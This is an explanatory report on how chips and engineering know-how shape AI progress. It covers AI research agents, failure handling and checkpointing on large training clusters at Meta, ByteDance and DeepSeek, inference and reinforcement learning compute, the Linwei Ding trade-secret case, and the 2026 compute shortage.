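Part of that internal use is AI agents doing research. An agent is a model that can take actions such as writing and running code. A research agent proposes a change, writes the code, starts an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. Generating the agent's reasoning and code takes chips for inference, and running the experiments takes more chips. Agents can therefore replace much of the work of human researchers, but the experiments still need compute.

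In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, gave an AI agent one H100 and a small model to improve. Each experiment took about five minutes. Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy said he had not found these adjustments himself. Because about 97% of the attempts failed, the search was practical only because each one used so little compute.

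Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a more ambitious test the company ran, in which AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weaker model's performance on its own and the stronger model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' result, which came from small models, "didn't transfer cleanly" to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

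Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers a company's chips could supply if AI systems became as good as human experts. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks that take a person up to eight hours, models used about 500,000 tokens, which implies the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, they put the figure between 2 million and 200 million. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so even at the low end there would be less than one chip per researcher for experiments, and running the agents would also take chips. Experiment compute would be scarce relative to labour, so progress would depend heavily on how well the agents chose their experiments.

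### How much faster research has become

Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI's role in its R&D is growing rapidly. The company reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a test of speeding up the code that trains a small model, Claude made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Chan and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure showing that the share of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

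Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed these numbers, and most of them measure activity or performance on set tasks rather than progress in know-how. The company says that eightfold growth in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and it believes its staff overestimated their gains when they reported producing about four times as much with AI. Its 52-fold result comes from a task with a fixed goal and a quick test of success, the kind of task agents do best. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model, still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. They add that a frontier training run can take three months or more, which adding agents can't easily shorten.

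Cunningham and Shetty offer an explanation for why agents can be useful without causing a lasting acceleration. They compare improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an agent can reach only the share λ that hangs low enough. The share of apples remaining is:

λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

Here h is human effort and a is agent effort, each multiplied by how quickly that kind of effort finds apples. Suppose λ is 0.3 and no human works on the problem. Then 81% of the apples remain at a = 1, 74% at a = 2, and 70.5% at a = 4. More agent effort can't bring the share below 70%, so people have to find the rest until a better model can reach higher apples.

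Records from the GPT-2 speed contest are consistent with this. Two improvements that AI systems contributed saved about 1.2% and 0.9% of the training time, while Muon saved 21%. Google reported larger gains from AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better programs. It made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, and it found a better way of scheduling jobs that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute, which is a very large number of chips.

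The comparison is a simple model, and its evidence dates from March 2026 or earlier, so newer agents may do better. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of how much human work an agent can match on these problems range from a week to a month. The estimates also leave out the compute needed for experiments. If the model is roughly right, a developer gains little from running ten times as many copies of the same agent on a problem, and much more from having a better agent before its rivals do.

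Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find it hardest to improve pretraining, because checking whether a change works at scale is slow and takes a lot of compute. They expect agents to do better at improving the instructions and software around a finished model, where each test takes little compute. If they are right, a developer with few chips can test the kind of know-how that agents produce most easily.

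## Engineering records from large training clusters

Some know-how is hard to develop without a large cluster, because the problems it solves appear only when thousands of chips work on one model. Engineers have to divide the model and its data among the chips, keep the chips synchronized, and restart quickly when something breaks. Several companies have published records of this work that allow a rough estimate of how many chips the skill is worth.

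### Dividing one model among thousands of chips

Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, is a well-documented example. The largest version has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. The chips Meta used hold 80 gigabytes each, so storing the weights alone takes more than ten chips. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained this model on up to 16,384 H100 chips and divided the work in three main ways.

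In tensor parallelism, several chips each do part of the same calculation and combine the results. In pipeline parallelism, one group of chips handles the first layers of the network and passes its results to the group that handles the next layers. In data parallelism, copies of the model process different text, then exchange results so that every copy makes the same adjustment to its weights. Meta split each calculation across 8 chips and lined up 16 such groups in a pipeline, so each copy of the model took 128 chips, and Meta ran 128 copies.

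Chips that share a calculation exchange data constantly, so Meta kept each group of 8 inside one server, where the links are fastest. Slower links can connect separate copies of the model, because the copies mostly need to synchronize once per training step. Meta's network provided full bandwidth within a block of 3,072 chips but only a seventh of that between blocks. A careless assignment of work to chips would have left thousands of them waiting for data.

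Engineers measure the result as utilisation, the useful calculation a cluster does as a share of its theoretical maximum. Meta reached 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384. Both figures are above the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume in their cost estimates, but they exclude time lost to breakdowns.

### What better software was worth at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has measured the value of this skill most directly. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares the company's training software with Megatron-LM, the open-source Nvidia software that ByteDance had started from, on a model with 175 billion weights trained on clusters of different sizes. The last column below is the number of chips multiplied by the relative gain.

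| Chips | Utilisation with Megatron-LM | Utilisation with MegaScale | Gain | Equivalent in extra chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 48.7% | 59.1% | 1.21× | 700 |
| 6,144 | 47.8% | 57.3% | 1.20× | 1,200 |
| 8,192 | 43.3% | 54.9% | 1.27× | 2,200 |
| 12,288 | 41.2% | 55.2% | 1.34× | 4,200 |

When the cluster had four times as many chips, the software's gain was equivalent to six times as many extra chips, as expected of a technique whose benefit grows with scale. But part of this pattern comes from the test, because Jiang's team kept the amount of text per step constant, so each chip in a larger cluster had less to calculate between exchanges of data. When they used a larger model and let the text grow with the cluster, Megatron-LM's utilisation fell by only 1.6% as the cluster grew. The software also helped small clusters, with gains of 1.23× to 1.32× on 256 to 1,024 chips.

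Some of the gain came from changes other than cluster engineering. On 256 chips, the full set of changes raised utilisation by 17.6 percentage points, of which 5.6 came from simplifying the model's design and 3.0 from using larger batches of text. The largest contribution, 6.2 points, came from letting chips calculate while they exchange data.

Slow machines, which engineers call stragglers, are a separate problem. A training step ends when the last chip finishes, so one slow server holds up the whole job. ByteDance found that about 0.5% of its machines were much slower than the rest, although ordinary tests of single chips had shown no difference. At that rate, a job on 60 servers has about a one in four chance of including a slow one, and a job on 1,536 servers (12,288 chips) is practically certain to include several.

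ByteDance also saw efficiency decline as a run went on. Its engineers eventually traced this to code, including the automatic clearing of unused memory, that interrupted different machines at different moments. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns caused by network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

### How often a large cluster fails

Meta's Llama 3 training job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, and the other 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Because all the chips work in step, a single failure can force the whole job to restart. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant help from staff.

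If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a 100,000-chip cluster with Llama 3's failure rate would stop every 30 minutes. The assumption fits some records better than others. It predicts a failure every four or five days on 480 chips, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week during training on a cluster of that size. But *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta job on 1,024 chips that failed every 7.9 hours, about six times as often as the assumption predicts.

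Meta has since run larger jobs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers on a job with about 32,000 chips. The rate for Llama 3 was 3.8, so Meta's clusters had become more reliable. But the paper puts the expected time between failures at only 18 minutes for 100,000 chips, much shorter than the improved rate implies.

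| Basis for the estimate | Time between failures at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 job, scaled in proportion | 30 minutes |
| Meta's 32,000-chip job, scaled in proportion | 50 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues' own estimate | 18 minutes |
| Network links alone, if each lasts five years on average (*MCCL*) | Under 30 minutes |

The estimates differ by almost a factor of three, but all are under an hour, while a frontier training run can last for months.

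### What a faster save is worth

Engineers limit the work lost to failures by regularly saving checkpoints, which are copies of the training run's state. After a failure, they restart from the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat.

Suppose that a save stops training for s minutes, that the cluster fails every M minutes, and that the team saves every t minutes. Saving takes a share s/t of the time. A failure destroys t/2 minutes of work on average, which is a share t/(2M). The total is smallest when t = √(2sM), and the lost share is then about:

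√(2s/M)

With a failure every 3.1 hours, the Llama 3 cluster should save about every 19 minutes if each save takes one minute, and it wastes about 10% of its time. A cluster of 100,000 chips with a failure every 30 minutes would waste about 26% with the same one-minute save. The table shows the effect of cutting the save to five seconds, assuming one failure a week for the small cluster.

| Chips | Time between failures | Lost with a one-minute save | Lost with a five-second save | Equivalent in extra chips |
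|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 1 week | 1.4% | 0.4% | 5 |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 10% | 3% | 1,200 |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 26% | 7% | 18,000 |

The same know-how is worth 18,000 chips to the owner of the largest cluster, five chips to the owner of the smallest, and nothing to someone without a cluster. A five-second pause is realistic, since ByteDance's chips copy their state to the server's ordinary memory within several seconds and then resume computing while a separate process moves the copy to permanent storage.

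The formula leaves out restart time, which becomes the larger problem as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting took up to 10 minutes on about 100,000 chips, even after much work to shorten it. A restart involves replacing the broken server and rebuilding the connections between chips, and the first training step afterward takes minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. Rebuilding connections took 17 seconds on 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds on 98,000. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart, the cluster does useful work at most 44% of the time, however quickly it saves.

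Meta redesigned its system so that a chip failure no longer requires restarting every chip. The new design divides 98,000 chips into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group goes offline for repair and the other 11 continue. The repaired group then copies the current weights from the others and rejoins. Training stops for about 3 minutes instead of 10 and runs at eleven-twelfths of full speed for the other 7. This raises useful time to 80%.

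On 98,000 chips, raising useful time from 44% to 80% means about 35,000 more chips doing useful work on average. If failures came every 50 minutes, as Meta's 32,000-chip record implies, useful time would rise from 80% to 93%, or about 13,000 more chips. The evidence for the design is also thin. The team ran one short test at full size, in which it deliberately shut down a group. It checked the effect on model quality with only 256 chips, explaining that almost no company can afford repeated experiments at full scale.

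### Errors that nobody notices

Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong results. These silent errors can spread through the weights and corrupt later checkpoints, so restarting from the last checkpoint may not help. Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to silent errors. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a Google estimate that one occurred every week or two during Gemini training.

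Numerical problems are rare but take a lot of expert time. On Meta's 32,000-chip job, they caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values, and the team had to work out which server held them. Meta then built a tool that runs the same small training job repeatedly on one server and checks that the results match exactly.

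Smaller teams use simpler checks. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes training runs on the American supercomputer Aurora in which every chip tested its own results for invalid numbers. If a test found one, the job stopped before the error could reach a checkpoint, then restarted with a spare server. This method catches a calculation that produces an invalid number but misses one that produces a plausible wrong answer.

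### Slower links and weaker chips

All of these examples favour the developer with more chips. But engineering can also make up for worse hardware, and the best-documented case is DeepSeek. The company trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia had made the H800 as a version of the H100 with slower links between chips in the same server, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

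*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) explains how DeepSeek designed the model around this limit. The company avoided tensor parallelism during training because that method depends most on the slower links. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to 8 of 256 specialised parts, called experts. If those 8 were on different servers, the chip would have to send the token over the network 8 times. DeepSeek therefore put the experts in eight groups, one to a server, and required the model to choose from at most four groups per token. The network carries each token to a server once, and the links inside the server pass it to the experts there.

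DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the memory needed for the weights and the traffic at one stage of the exchange. The team tested the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights before using it in the full run, and it reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%.

With this workaround, DeepSeek reached a utilisation of 39% to 44%, depending on how one counts the calculations, which is close to what Meta achieved with full-speed links. The comparison favours DeepSeek, because it used an eighth as many chips and because the figure is based on the chips' maximum 16-bit speed, although they do 8-bit arithmetic faster. But the workaround kept up to 20 of the processing units on each chip busy moving data during training. The closely related H100 has 132 of these units.

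Limiting the choice of experts mostly compensates for the slower links, so it helps a company with full-speed chips less. Here scarcity prompted an invention that helps the constrained developer most, as the Brookings commentary predicted. The 8-bit method helps everyone, and DeepSeek has published its code for both the arithmetic and the communication.

Engineering did not make up for having fewer chips. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over two thousand, about an eighth as many. Its engineers, Zhao and colleagues, attribute this to "policy and regulatory constraints". This was one cluster, and the report that Amodei cites suggests that DeepSeek may have owned many more chips elsewhere.

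Huawei, which makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, has concentrated on connecting more chips together. Its Ascend chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's best. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes the CloudMatrix384, which connects 384 Ascend chips in 48 servers through one fast network. Nvidia's comparable product connects 72 chips.

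This strategy needs more cluster engineering. If a chip does half as much work, a developer needs twice as many, and if each one breaks down as often as the faster chip, the cluster fails twice as often. By the formula above, the share of time spent saving progress and redoing lost work rises by a factor of 1.4. More chips also mean more network equipment that can fail.

Huawei's published results show progress and a remaining gap. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), the company trained a large model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30.0% utilisation and considers the results comparable to those of DeepSeek's R1. It used simulations to choose the model's design, which reduced the number of expensive experiments on real hardware. For a smaller model, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that software improvements raised utilisation by 35% in relative terms. On a 6,000-chip cluster, that gain would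 be equivalent to adding about 2,100 chips. These are Huawei's own figures for a product it sells, and the chips differ too much from Nvidia's to compare utilisation exactly.

### Spreading a run over several sites

A developer who cannot build one very large data centre might connect several smaller ones. Meta has done this over short distances, in a test that used 98,000 chips in four nearby buildings. A message between buildings took 30 times as long as one within a rack of servers, so Meta kept each group of 8,192 chips in one building, and only the slower exchange between groups ran between buildings.

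Training Llama 3 across two distant sites, each with 8,192 chips, would have required a connection of about 1.1 terabits per second in each direction. With 16 million tokens per step, the chips would have finished a step about every six seconds, and each site would have had to send the other 810 gigabytes in that time. The required bandwidth is about a third of the network capacity of a single DeepSeek server, which has eight cards of 400 gigabits per second. A rich company with its own fibre could provide it, but ordinary internet connections could not.

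The alternative is to let each site train alone for a while and then combine the results. Combining them every 100 steps cuts the traffic to about 11 gigabits per second. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

Spreading a training run across sites reduces the need to have the chips in one place, but it does not reduce the number of chips needed, and may raise it if quality suffers. It therefore weakens the argument that large clusters are hard to hide more than it weakens limits on chip sales.

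### How the skill spreads

Much cluster know-how is public. ByteDance built its software on Nvidia's, and Meta's communication software for Llama 3 is a modified version of an Nvidia library. Companies also publish their solutions, though often years after they start using them. Some know-how is sold as a service. In *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia reports that its fault-tracking service multiplied the average time between failures on its own cluster by 3.3, which by the formula would cut the time lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work by almost half. Nvidia sells the service, so it has an interest in reporting a large improvement.

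Teams can also practise without a large cluster. Before its new chips arrived, Meta simulated a 100,000-chip job on ordinary processors and found that the job's groups needed 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later took the same time. This method can test coordination software but cannot reveal faults in the AI chips.

Those faults change from one cluster to the next. Faulty processors were the largest cause of unexpected interruptions during the Llama 3 run. On Meta's 32,000-chip job they ranked fourth, behind memory faults and a type of internal connection that had caused almost no trouble before. A team that used the Llama 3 report to prepare for that job would have concentrated on the wrong problem. Running the chips therefore produces some of this know-how, since the owner of a new cluster is the first to learn how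 it fails.

Engineers also learn useful lessons from small clusters. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of a 102-billion-weight model on 60 servers, where correcting a mismatch between number formats made training 13.7% faster. Staff spread such experience when they change employers. Two of the people who wrote Meta's paper on 100,000-chip training were working for other AI companies by the time it appeared.

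This kind of know-how can also be stolen. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he copied confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. At his trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

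While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated, which mentions experience with Google's "ten-thousand-card" platform and continues, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also applied to a Chinese government programme for attracting experts, writing in his application that he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level", according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

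A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities connected with him.

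Ding's case shows that he thought cluster engineering was worth stealing and pitching to investors. It is weaker evidence that stolen documents are enough to build a cluster, because the trial was about what he took and planned, and he was also offering his own experience at Google. Any company that used the files would still have needed thousands of chips, and many of the files described chips that Google designs for itself.

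## Inference and reinforcement learning as demands for chips

Cluster engineering matters most while a model is in training. After training, the developer needs chips to run the model for as long as people use it.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips calculate with the model's weights for every token. An answer twice as long takes about twice as much chip time, and a million users take about a million times as much as one. Rollouts in reinforcement learning are also inference and use chips in the same way. Training takes the same amount of chip time whether ten people use the finished model or a billion.

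### More tokens from each chip

Developers have several ways to cut the chip time per token, the simplest of which is batching. A chip often spends longer fetching weights from its memory than calculating with them, so batching saves time by fetching each weight once and using it for many requests. In early 2025 DeepSeek published a day's statistics for its V3 and R1 service, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. An eight-chip server generated about 14,800 tokens a second, while each user received 20 to 22, so one server was generating about 700 replies at once. Larger batches make each user wait longer, which limits how large an operator can make them.

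Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic. DeepSeek's V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, about an eighteenth. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that because different tokens need different experts, a large batch may force the chips to fetch nearly all the weights, and the operator needs many more users to reach the same economy of scale. Storage also sets a minimum size for the hardware. At one byte each, the weights take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. A small operator therefore benefits less from the same published design than a company with enough users to keep big batches full.

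To write each token, a Transformer relates it to all the earlier ones. Attention caching stores the intermediate results on the chips, so the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again each time. On the day DeepSeek described, each new token drew on an average of 4,989 cached tokens. The company also keeps results from previous requests on disk, and these covered 56% of the 608 billion input tokens.

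Caching matters even more for agents, which send the history of a task back to the model at every step. If an agent takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 2.55 million input tokens without a cache and 100,000 with one. But the cache for each open conversation takes up memory that could serve another user. In a test that replays real coding sessions, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* finds that the cost per token depends on cache capacity and the links between servers as well as on chip speed.

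Lower precision saves memory in inference as well as in training. According to Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek serves its models in the same mostly 8-bit formats it trained them in, and keeps 16 bits for the core of the attention calculation.

Drafting, which engineers call speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps them up to the first mistake, which it corrects. If the small model makes k guesses and each is right with probability p, the average number of tokens per pass is:

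(1 − p^(k+1)) / (1 − p)

With four guesses that are each right 80% of the time, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. But each pass does the arithmetic for five tokens, or about 50% more per token kept. Drafting speeds up replies when chips have spare arithmetic capacity, but helps much less when a server's batches are already full.

These methods spread quickly. About two months after DeepSeek's disclosure, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) described open-source software that nearly matched DeepSeek's throughput when run on 96 H100s. Running it cost $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. Tuning software to a new model can also bring large gains. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in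 26 days, though much of that is probably due to how poorly the first version ran.

### Sizing a fleet

Efficiency and use together determine how many chips a service needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 100 million users and writes 20,000 tokens a day for each of them. That is 2 trillion tokens a day, or about 23 million a second. A chip can write 1,000 tokens a second, but the operator has to build for the busiest hours, so the fleet runs at half load on average and each chip averages 500 tokens a second.

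| Situation | Tokens per day | Average tokens per second per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 trillion | 500 | 46,000 |
| Compute per token halves | 2 trillion | 1,000 | 23,000 |
| Agents then raise use tenfold | 20 trillion | 1,000 | 231,000 |

DeepSeek's record suggests that the assumed speed is about right. Its service generated 168 billion tokens in a day on an average of 1,814 chips, or about 1,070 tokens a second per chip, while those chips also processed users' input. At its peak the service used 2,224 chips, slightly more than the 2,048 that trained V3.

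The second row is the case for know-how as a replacement for chips, and the third is the case against. Cheaper tokens alone might not produce the third row. At the price elasticity of 1.1 mentioned earlier, halving the compute per token would leave the service needing roughly 50,000 chips. Reaching 231,000 requires people to start using models for something new, such as agents that work for hours. Lower prices help make such products affordable, but better models and new software also contribute, so only part of the increase comes from efficiency.

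The example also shows that, in one way, chips matter more for serving models than for training them. A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips and the same techniques can train a model just one step behind, but can serve only a tenth as many users with a model of the same size.

### Rollouts

In reinforcement learning, a model generates tokens by attempting tasks instead of answering users, so the total is the number of tasks times the attempts at each task times the tokens in each attempt. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to train its V3.2 model. If the model made 100 attempts at each task and wrote 50,000 tokens per attempt (both invented figures), it would generate about 123 billion tokens. That is less than DeepSeek's users received on the day the company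 described.

A technique that halves the compute per token halves the number of chips these rollouts need. But a developer can use the freed chips for harder tasks. Kourabi and Patel, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explain that harder tasks generally need more rollouts. Harder tasks also tend to take longer. If rollouts per task and tokens per rollout both grew tenfold, the developer would need fifty times as much chip time as before, even after the halving.

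Rollouts are easier to schedule than customers' requests. Nobody is waiting for an individual reply, so the developer can use large batches and run them when customers are asleep. DeepSeek moves chips from its service to research and training at night. Batch size is still limited, because packing more rollouts onto a chip slows each one, and the next weight update has to wait for them to finish.

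Reinforcement learning needs training tasks as well as chips, and Kourabi and Patel report that developers have to build most of these tasks from scratch. One automated project produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes, a yield of under 5%. Copies of commercial websites, on which models practise clicking and typing, often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A developer without enough good tasks gains little from more chips for rollouts.

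There is little public information on reinforcement learning's share of training compute. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, was spending about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining at the start of 2026. They put Google's figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, at probably under 5%, and think Google spent more on Gemini 3 but still less than other leading companies. Post-training includes other work, so reinforcement learning's share was smaller still. These estimates come from an analyst firm that does not give its calculations. Kourabi and Patel give no percentage for OpenAI, but they believe that its main models from o1 to the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, about 18 months of progress came from post-training, mostly from spending more compute on reinforcement learning.

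While reinforcement learning takes a small share of training compute, it can grow a lot without adding much to the total. Suppose rollouts and the related training take 5% as much compute as pretraining. Increasing them tenfold raises the total by only 43%. Another tenfold increase quadruples the new total, which few developers could afford. This fits Amodei's account of how DeepSeek could match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and of why he expected that opportunity to be temporary.

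### Cheaper answers and dearer frontier runs

Prices are one check on how efficiency and use have combined so far. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated what it cost to run models on three tests by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on the market, with data from April 2024 to November 2025. It then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, and repeated the analysis for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Competition keeps profit margins on these models low, so their prices follow technical costs more closely.

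| Test | Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | 90% range | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, without the effect of cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | Too few models | Too few models |

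The last column is the part that know-how explains. It is about 3× a year, close to the older estimates for pretraining. The range for SWE-bench Verified is wide and includes the possibility of no progress.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This can happen even as the price of inference falls. In the paper's example, the price falls tenfold, but raising the score by 1% takes a hundred times as much inference, so the leading model costs ten times more to run. Newer models are larger, and they write long chains of reasoning before they answer. According to the paper, the cost of reinforcement learning probably follows the same trend, because it needs large numbers of rollouts on increasingly difficult tasks.

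The rise in frontier costs is less certain than the fall in the cost of a fixed score, since only five to seven record-setting models per test support it. The benefit of the extra spending also varied by test. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast once the authors held the cost of running the test constant. Spending made little difference on the mathematics and software tests, where the authors suggest that reinforcement learning improved performance without making answers more expensive. The data stop before 2026, when agents became much more common.

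Developers can also make inference cheaper by using more compute for training. Tadepalli cites an estimate that one to two orders of magnitude more training compute can cut inference compute by about one order of magnitude, through distillation or by training a small model for longer than usual. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people can recover the cost of the extra training, unlike one with few users, so here again the developer with more chips and more customers can get cheaper tokens.

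### The shortage of 2026

In February 2025, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson*, by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, argued that chips for serving models would become more important because reasoning models give better answers when they have more compute to think with. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from the same period, predicted that developers outside China would adopt DeepSeek's techniques without cutting their compute budgets.

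Spending since then fits both predictions. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects capital expenditure of up to $200 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the part spent on serving customers more than doubled, from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion, while revenue rose 14-fold. Revenue per dollar of serving cost therefore grew about sixfold, through some combination of better efficiency, pricing and fuller use of chips.

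Electricity use is rising too. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power this year, enough to supply every home in Chicago, and aims to double that next year, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. In June the American energy regulator told all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

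The rental price of older chips is better evidence on whether efficiency is reducing the need for hardware, because older chips should get cheaper to rent if better software is making chips plentiful. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract instead rose 60% in a year, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Nvidia has released faster chips since the H100, so the increase is not a premium for the newest technology. Some of it may come from reduced supply, however, because cloud companies now prefer multi-year contracts, which leaves fewer chips for shorter ones.

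Developers have also rationed access. Anthropic limited free use of its products and raised some prices because it lacked the compute to meet demand for Claude Code, its programming tool. Amodei asked Meta for spare capacity, but Meta declined for the time being. *Google Limits Meta's Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges* (Curry, 2026) describes reports that Google restricted Meta's use of Gemini because demand had strained Google's capacity, and that this delayed some projects.

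The shortage affects ordinary customers too. Patience, a technology analyst, cites a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. The question covered subscription allowances as well as capacity shortages, and a company may set an allowance simply to control its costs. Elon Musk gave that reason for tighter limits on Grok Bot, an AI agent, writing that the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* reports. Users see the same message whether a limit is due to a shortage or to cost control, so limits on use are good evidence of a chip shortage only when the company or its suppliers confirm one.

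Researchers at Google compete for chips. Noam Shazeer, whom the company had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's chip allocation in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Google designs its own chips and has some of the best efficiency engineers in the world, but this know-how has not ended the shortage.

Computing capacity depends on more than chips. Tom Brown, who runs compute at Anthropic, blames the shortage on a lack of power and labour. Building delays and local opposition to data centres also hold up new capacity. A technique that gets more tokens from each chip also reduces the electricity and data-centre space needed for the same output, which makes it more valuable while those are scarce.

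### Need or optimism

Rising spending is weaker evidence of need than it looks, because companies order chips long before they know how many they will use. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion through 2045 under contracts it largely cannot cancel. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that the company has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows what customers will want. Such contracts reflect the expectations of executives and investors, which could be wrong.

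Some of the demand is also self-reinforcing. Companies that fear a shortage sign up for more capacity than they need, which makes the shortage worse. Some start-ups rented capacity for a surge of customers that never came and had to resell it. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $100 billion with each of them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes this arrangement as circular. If investors lost confidence, part of this demand would disappear even if the technology worked as well as before.

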